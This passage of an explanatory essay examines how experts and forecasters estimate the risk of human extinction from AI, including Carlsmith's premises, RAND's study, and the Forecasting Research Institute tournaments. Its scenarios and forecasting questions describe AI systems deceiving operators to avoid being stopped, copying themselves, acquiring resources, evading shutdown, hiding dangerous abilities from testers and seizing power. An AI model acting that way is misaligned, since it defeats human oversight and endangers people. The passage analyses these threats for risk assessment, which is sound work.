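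To check his result, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and got about 5% again. He also tried versions phrased in terms of survival. But he adjusted the numbers to be consistent, so their agreement barely tests his estimate, and he doesn't claim that reformulating the argument removes much of the bias.

Errors in the separate steps also compound. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is ten percentage points too high, the correct combined probability is 1.6%. If each is ten points too low (five for the last, which can't exceed 100%), it is 12.7%. titotal notes that multiplying many uncertain values tends to produce a lognormal distribution, whose plausible values can span orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

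This range is wide, but much narrower than the range for war. Reasonable changes to the six probabilities can't lower the estimate from 5% to 10⁻¹⁴. That would require the six premises to average about 1 in 200, including the first two, which the superforecasters put at 80% and 90%.

Thorstad objects to a step in Carlsmith's argument that comes before the multiplication. Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that money, computing power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek them. Thorstad replies that an agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful for its goal, let alone pursue it until humanity has lost control. He finds that Carlsmith gives very little argument for why usefulness would lead to such pursuit.

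Thorstad is right that the step needs support. Most people would find more power useful, yet they don't try to overthrow the state. But people are restrained by others of about equal strength, by upbringing and by conscience, and an AI may lack these restraints. If his criticism cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 4%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would still be 0.5%. Lowering that estimate to one in a million through this premise alone would require a probability below 1 in 100,000 for the premise, and gaps in somebody else's argument can't justify that much confidence that it is false.

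Carlsmith has two broader doubts about his own estimate. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. Their agreement adds little evidence, just as ten experts who all run the same simulation count as one source.

### How an AI might kill everyone

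In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its defence work, asked whether AI could cause human extinction rather than just a loss of control. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

The Sociable reports that RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately making the climate unlivable. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult. They found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone and considered pandemics the bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's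 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom.

RAND's ranking of the routes agrees with the separate estimates for each weapon. A nuclear war could starve billions but leave many survivors, while a contagious agent can spread to people in hiding. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people, and Rodriguez considered extinction fairly unlikely with that many survivors. But an AI, unlike a famine or a virus, could search for them.

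The researchers also list four conditions an AI would have to meet to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. If each condition had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. But they are unlikely to be independent. A system that could deceive its operators for years could more easily gain control of laboratories and factories, and one that already ran automated factories would be closer to being able to run without people. If the four conditions always occurred together, the chance of meeting them all would be 10%.

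One critic was not reassured that RAND set nuclear war aside only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Another reader replied that the study was about extinction, and that the critic should first name a strategy RAND had missed. That demand is reasonable, but people's failure to name a strategy is not strong evidence that none exists. If human analysts had a 50% chance of finding a workable strategy that existed, their failure to find one has a Bayes factor of only 2 against its existence. If finding the strategy takes more than human intelligence, the factor is close to 1.

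*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central difficulty in analysing the risks of advanced AI is that analysts can't give a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of. They also tend to infer future dangers only from past experience, a habit known as the Lucretius problem. The paper proposes that researchers systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine this with quantitative analysis. This would lengthen the list of dangers, but it could also inflate the total risk estimate, because somebody has to guess a probability for each new scenario. RAND's approach of trying to work out in physical detail how each scenario could happen is a useful check on that.

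RAND's method also leaves out gradual displacement, the danger that most concerns Grilo. Carlsmith points out that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. Humans might then die out much later, without any plan to kill them, because the AI systems in charge had taken the land and energy that humans needed.

### Whether this century is special

Some people doubt high estimates of AI risk because they imply that the present is an unusually influential time. MacAskill's prior that this is the most influential century is 1 in 100,000, which follows if each of 100,000 centuries, or ten million years, is equally likely to be the most influential.

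Ord disputed the prior in the discussion of MacAskill's essay. He thought it a mistake to spread the probability evenly over such a long future and suggested something closer to Laplace's rule of succession. If a decisive event has failed to occur in n centuries, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) in the next one. The result depends on where we start counting. The last column of the table uses a Bayes factor of 100, the most that MacAskill would allow:

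| Starting point | Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 | Estimate after a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 equally likely centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| First *Homo sapiens*, 2,000 centuries ago | 1 in 2,002 | 220 | 4.8% |
| First farmers, about 100 centuries ago | 1 in 102 | 11 | 50% |

The same evidence therefore leads to 0.1% or 50%. MacAskill and Ord both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about what an ignorant observer should assume.

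Using MacAskill's even spread against extinction estimates assumes much of what the sceptic wants to conclude. The spread covers 100,000 centuries, so it requires humanity to survive for another ten million years or so, which is possible only if the risk per century is very low. Ord's version relies on the rule of succession, which would give a high chance to anything that has never happened, including events we have good reason to consider impossible. Its answer also changes by a factor of 20 depending on whether one counts 2,000 centuries or 100.

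Neither prior applies directly to AI risk. A century could be the most influential in history because people made wise decisions and nobody died. And if the danger comes from a technology that requires computers, the centuries before computers are poor evidence about how dangerous it is.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that someone can support a probability with a record of similar events, as insurers do, or with a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. AI extinction has neither, they say, so any estimate of it is personal judgement expressed as a number.

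Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record forecasters cite on other questions is little evidence of how well they predict very rare events. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of ten disasters that each have a true chance of 1 in 10,000. Her estimates are a hundred times too high, but there is a 99.9% chance that none of the disasters happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of none would still have been 90%. The Bayes factor between the two estimates is therefore only 1.1, and reaching a factor of 100 would take about 460 such forecasts with no disaster.

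They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That works well for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring developers to report accidents, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt burdensome ones. A government deciding whether to halt the training of the most advanced systems has to treat the risk as either large enough to justify a halt or too small, even if it never states a number. Their criticism applies equally to low estimates, because a minister who dismisses the risk as negligible has no better record or theory to support her than one who puts it at 10%.

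A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power. In the essay's terms, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because every new observation of an orbit is evidence about it.

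The essay's example is a dispute between Nick Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an asteroid. The essay treats each outlook as a programming language. Some futures have a short description in one language and a long one in the other. A standard way of setting priors halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so a theory that takes ten more bits in one language starts out about a thousand times less probable in that language.

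Evidence could overcome that difference only if the two outlooks had predicted different things. According to the essay, both predict the history of AI so far about equally well, so the Bayes factor between them is close to one. Suppose the risk is 30% under a high-risk model and 0.01% under a low-risk one. Someone who is 99% sure of the first model has a weighted average of 29.7%, and someone who is 99% sure of the second has 0.31%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of one will leave them almost 30 percentage points apart, however much of it they read.

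New evidence may even drive them further apart. In one of the essay's examples, a new AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person might take this as proof that AI is becoming dangerous, and the other as good news for the people who repair software. The two people are about 13 bits apart. If every observation brought them one bit closer, they would agree after 13 observations. If 40% of observations pushed them one bit further apart instead, agreement would take about 66 on average, and if 49% did, more than 600. If more than half did, they might never agree.

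A commenter objected that intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to predict the result if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The commenter added that strong evidence is common, and that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics ought to be enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the dispute about AI. The essay's author accepted the meteor example because the aliens would agree about how meteors work, but answered that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. More data helps only if it is more probable under one theory than the other.

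That is correct as mathematics, but the essay doesn't show that the Bayes factor is close to one. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises have consequences we can look for before any catastrophe, such as systems that behave well in tests and badly in use. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control should give those a lower probability than someone who accepts the premises. The essay also allows the statement that a risk lies between 0.3% and 30%, which would already contradict any estimate in the trillionths.

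Its second argument is that no finite simulation of the future can show an existential catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because people might recover the day after the simulation ends. The essay relates this to the halting problem in computer science, where no general procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Any workable rule for recognising a permanent loss will therefore misclassify some futures, and people with rival outlooks will choose different rules.

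This is a serious problem for Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, but not for estimates of extinction risk over a fixed period. Whether any humans are alive on 1 January 2100 has a definite answer on that date, and a simulation that runs until then can give that answer.

The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on how each would change its estimate if the event happened. It suggests an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. Suppose the chance of this within ten years is 50% under the high-risk model and 2% under the low-risk model. If it happened, the Bayes factor would be 25, and the more optimistic person would raise her estimate from 0.31% to about 6%. Ten years without it would lower the other person's estimate only from 29.7% to 29.4%.

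## A forecasting tournament and the effect of how the question is put

Ord's table of risks and Carlsmith's six probabilities each record what one person thinks. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers, but they could not find a survey that had asked a large group the same questions about extinction. Their research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran one in 2022 as a competition called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger explains how it worked in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

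According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the biological results with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had earned the title by making accurate short-run forecasts, over a year or two, on subjects such as elections and the price of gold. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, including three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI, so that any disagreement would be about the same event.

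Participants first gave their forecasts alone. Then they discussed them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and wrote down their reasons.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers had to reward something else. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. The tournament also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the idea was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could agree on.

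### What the two groups predicted

These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
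| Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |

For AI, nuclear war and pathogens, "experts" means people who study that particular danger. The pathogen figures, which also came up in the dispute between Thorstad and his critics, come from outside the main tournament. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, notes that the main tournament had no questions about extinction from disease because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

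Karger was struck by the row for natural causes. He had thought that experts might give higher numbers than superforecasters for everything, but the two groups agreed on this risk, for which both could use a record of asteroid impacts. Both put it at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 1/22 of the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival.

The two rows for AI suggest that, if AI did kill a tenth of humanity, the experts would put the chance of it killing everyone at about 25% and the superforecasters at about 19%. These figures come from dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for losing a tenth of humanity, and they are rough because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of the ratios. Nearly all of the groups' disagreement is about whether AI will cause a disaster of that size.

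Both groups could be wrong in the same direction, and Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between their estimates. Who took part may also have affected the medians. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested in taking part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the danger to join.

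### Four months of argument

At the first stage, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Measured in bits, like Grilo's prior, the experts' estimate fell by one bit and the superforecasters' by less than half a bit. The superforecasters had moved away from the experts' view, and the two groups were still three bits apart.

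Karger doubts that the debate did much to cause even this change. The experts may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

Some of the exchanges he read were unproductive. An expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecaster had a point, since a forecast copied from Ord adds no information to Ord's own. In others, one person pointed out a fact that the other had overlooked, and the other changed their forecast.

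The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2 to 3%. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's six premises had shown the same pattern.

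Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, asked why rational people with an incentive to persuade each other had not converged after exchanging millions of words. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that the participants were not weighing evidence as ideal Bayesians would. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

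The first finding is weak evidence of a bias, because someone who sincerely thinks AI will be dangerous in 2070 and fairly ordinary in 2025 would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. Misjudging other people's forecasts is better evidence, because the participants could have learned what others thought by listening. But even ideal reasoners would have kept disagreeing if they had already known most of the arguments, since hearing a familiar argument again has a Bayes factor of one.

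### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both answers fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists. At the least, we can infer little about how much someone knows from an answer of 2 or 3%, because people with no special knowledge say the same.

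The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them eight or ten examples of rare events with their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The ratio between the two answers for extinction from any cause is

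0.05 ÷ (1 ÷ 15,000,000) = 750,000,

or almost six orders of magnitude. For AI it is 600,000. Nothing in the new question was evidence about AI, war or disease, yet the answers moved as far as a Bayes factor of 750,000 would have moved them, which is between 19 and 20 bits. Moving from Grilo's prior for war to a 1% risk per century takes 31.

The graduates' first answer works out to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and their second to about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first is similar to Ord's estimates, and the second is close to the 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ that Grilo estimated for nuclear war from his inside view, before he averaged it with his prior.

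titotal attributes the shift to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure of a number to stay near one they have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people guessed that more African countries belonged to the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. He sees that the anchor could have worked in either form of the question. Lightning deaths and the phrase "1 in X" bring lotteries to mind, which could drag the answer down. But the percentages people use in daily life nearly all lie between 1 and 100, and hardly anyone says "0.00001%", so asking for a percentage could push the answer up.

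An anecdote of Karger's gives some support to the second reading. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then gave a figure of about 15%. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* makes the same case more generally, but without data. The commenter thinks that people who believe something has a 1 in 100 million chance will often say 1 in 100,000, because that already seems to cover the most unlikely things they can imagine, and that they rarely make the opposite mistake.

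A further survey supports the first reading. The institute removed the least likely examples from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have meant only that the risk is very small, in which case the number they gave depended on which examples were listed.

The graduates' lower answer is also hard to reconcile with estimates of the natural risks. Experts and superforecasters both put extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and the like at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher than the graduates' figure for all causes combined. This shows that the graduates did not reach their total by adding up the separate risks, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because Salotti would put the natural risk from impacts far below 0.004%.

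Examples of rare events can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that fatal stings are probably more common and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, but few people have similar knowledge of how extinction compares with lightning.

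Researchers can test which format is better by asking about rare events with known frequencies, then use the most accurate wording to ask about extinction. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov had begun such an experiment by 2024, and the first few hundred responses suggested that some methods work better than others. A method that works for bee stings might still fail for extinction, but it would be a better choice than one that fails for both.

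When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second form of the question on experts or superforecasters. Their answers might change less than the graduates' did. In the tournament they answered in percentages and still put the risk from natural causes at 0.004%, so the format didn't stop them from giving very low numbers when they thought a risk was that low. But they could look up a rate for asteroids, while for AI they had to rely on judgement, as the graduates did. If the second form lowered the AI experts' answer by a factor a thousand times smaller than it did for the graduates, 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

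### Ten orders of magnitude among AI experts

A median also doesn't show how widely people within each group disagree. In the tournament, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, with a median of 0.02%. A 2026 article by titotal charts these estimates as the chance of extinction within five years, but the experts gave them in 2022, so they covered about eight years.

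That is a range of 33 bits among 29 people in one field, as wide as the gap between Grilo's prior and Ord's figures. The same experts' estimates for 2100 were much closer together, mostly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, so high estimates can't differ by many orders of magnitude the way low ones can.

Grilo found that 10 of the 161 forecasts for nuclear extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and that eight of the ten came from superforecasters. If these people meant zero literally, no evidence could change their minds, because no Bayes factor can raise odds of zero. Grilo assumes they meant that the risk is astronomically low, and leaves their forecasts out of his averages. This biases the averages upwards, because it removes only the lowest answers. If we count each zero as 10⁻¹³ a year instead, his geometric mean for nuclear extinction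 falls from 9.37 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The choice of average matters less for the tournament forecasts than for the curves fitted to past wars, where the mean was 20 billion times the median. His highest and lowest averages of the forecasts differ by a factor of 12 to 179, depending on the danger. For nuclear war, the averages range from 9.37 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so even the lowest is 1.58 million times his own final estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

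This gap may be weaker evidence against Grilo than its size suggests. Over 150 people who had thought about the question for months mostly disagree with him by a factor of a million or more, but 1.58 million is about twice the factor by which rewording the question changed the graduates' estimates. Until someone repeats the experiment on forecasters like these, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from their knowledge of nuclear war and how much from answering in percentages.

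### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and language models then did far better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

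| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor in favor of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores together. Multiplying their Bayes factors as if they were independent gives about 65, or six bits in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but the real factor is probably much closer to that of a single result. This factor is also about how fast AI improves, so applying it to extinction requires showing that faster progress makes extinction more likely, and by how much.

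The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but it happened only in AI.

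Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The graduates surveyed from the public were much less accurate than either group, which is a reason to be careful with their answers about extinction in both formats.

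The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. People who were good at predicting the next three years were about as worried about 2100 as people who were bad at it, so short-run accuracy gives no reason to favor either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

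More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in the experts' favor, and if he doesn't, it will be about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favor. People's forecasts will differ less than that on most short-run questions. Karger found that participants who were very worried about AI and those who were hardly worried had made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the institute then asked each side directly what evidence would change its view.

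## Sceptics and worriers asked what would change their minds about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds about AI. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the worriers, were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), call this an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's views fairly and the two sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

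The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined that as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Ord's definition, which also counts a permanent dictatorship over billions of people.

The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worrier went from 25% to 20%. The worriers' odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Eight weeks of discussion closed less than one of the eight bits between the two groups.

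The arguments accounted for little of even that small change. Six worriers lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned that *Homo sapiens*' record of driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected. One sceptic doubled an estimate simply because most other people's were higher.

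The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, questioned outside experts and read texts on AI risk recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. That makes it harder to believe that they had never properly heard the case for worrying, as some critics had suspected of the superforecasters after the tournament. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and Open Philanthropy's staff had also recommended many of the worriers, so we can't infer from the two medians what experts or forecasters in general believe.

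The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The worriers' median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worriers gave 40%. Those outcomes include a halved population and widespread misery as well as extinction, so the groups may still disagree widely about the long-run chance of extinction. The median worrier gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Their dispute about the years before 2100 therefore wasn't mainly about whether a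 few people would survive.

### What an answer is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change somebody's mind, nearly all of which would happen by 2030 or not. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, a participant gave the probability of the event (C), the probability of an AI catastrophe (U), and the probability of a catastrophe if the event happens. These three numbers determine a fourth:

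P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

One question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A worrier whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding at 31.5%. If it came, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5%, which means that it would fall to 19.4% if it didn't. The Bayes factor of the finding is the ratio of the odds after it to the odds before:

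(0.305 ÷ 0.695) ÷ (0.229 ÷ 0.771) ≈ 1.48

Yael thinks the finding has a 42% chance of appearing if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 28% chance if it won't, so seeing it would provide little more than half a bit of evidence.

To compare questions, the researchers calculated the "value of information", the average size of the update over both possible answers. They measured an update from an estimate p to a new estimate r by

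D = r × log(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)]

Under a standard rule for grading forecasts, D is how much better a forecaster who has moved from p to r expects to score than if she had stayed at p. With logarithms to base ten, D for Yael is 0.0066 if the answer to the METR question is yes and 0.0016 if it is no. Weighting these by 31.5% and 68.5% gives 0.0032. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234, so the METR question is worth 1.35% as much.

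That was one of the worriers' better questions. The researchers picked the most valuable question for each person. The median value of that question was about 5% of the oracle's for the worriers and 10% for the sceptics.

They also looked for questions that would bring the two sides together, and the METR question came out best. Their example pairs Yael with a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk at 0.20%. Blake would go to 0.22% after a positive finding and 0.196% without one. The gap between them, now 22.7 percentage points, would widen to about 30 if the finding came and narrow to about 19 if it didn't. The researchers used a 22% chance of the finding, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. On average, that closes the gap by about one point. (On their logarithmic scale, it closes 5.35% of the disagreement.)

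Even this small convergence depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. By Yael's own numbers, Yael's estimate will stay at 22.9% on average. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall to 21.1% on average. If they had agreed on the probability of the finding, neither could have expected the gap in percentage points to shrink.

### What would move each side

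The table lists some of the questions that mattered most to sceptics or worriers. Before they considered any of these questions, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among worriers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, worriers | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Worriers' risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
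| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Two AI disasters, the second at least ten times the size of the first | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
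| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

These medians are rough because each group had only eleven people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the rankings by randomly resampling their data, and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

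The sceptics would respond mainly to demonstrations. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% if testers reported the three abilities, a Bayes factor of about 10. The same report would take Kim from 0.02% to 5%. Kim gave the finding a 1 in 1,000 chance, which implies a 25% chance of it if catastrophe is coming and less than 1 in 1,000 if it isn't, for a Bayes factor of about 260, or eight bits. Both sceptics consider this strong evidence but don't expect to see it.

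The worriers care more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. Each side would also pay most attention to its own people. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Among questions with answers by 2030, the worriers' most valuable was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Waiting for one's peers' conclusions is a reasonable way to learn about a technical subject, but if the peers are also waiting for each other, ten changes of mind could provide no more information than the first.

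On some questions, people in the same group would change their estimates in opposite directions. A positive finding from METR would raise five worriers' estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but would lower the estimate of another, called Ume, from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have the abilities being tested would hide them, so a system that showed them would probably be safe.

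The worriers also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent thinks such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and would raise the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 60%. Stella would lower it from 10% to 1%, because the question counts only output from AI that humans control. The same growth would therefore have a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favor of catastrophe for Vincent and 11 against it for Stella.

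Some popular topics had no value as evidence for the median member of either group. These included American growth averaging 4% a year until 2030, a legal requirement to test AI before release, and AI systems writing academic reviews and best-selling apps on their own. In several cases, the wording may have been the reason. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources, but published demonstrations of that tendency would not change their minds because they thought such papers were easy to produce.

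Each of the study's questions covered a single event, so the answers can't show what a sceptic would think after several surprises. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a method better suited to this, asking experts to build trees of questions in which the answer to one question changes the probabilities of the answers to later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute calls these trees simplified Bayesian networks.

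According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions through which the public can make the same forecasts, 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists took part between May 2022 and October 2023. Their main question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, which is below the range in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. Four earlier events proved the most informative:

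- AI takes over administrative power before 2030.
- Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubles every two years until 2030.
- A developer shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050.
- An AI catastrophe occurs before 2050, and the response to it is inadequate.

The last of these combines a disaster with society's reaction to it, which is where the superforecasters and Carlsmith had disagreed most about his six premises.

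### Updates one can see coming

Someone who says what would raise her estimate, and how likely that is to happen, also sets a minimum for her estimate today. Carlsmith explored this in a 2023 essay, after noticing that people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it.

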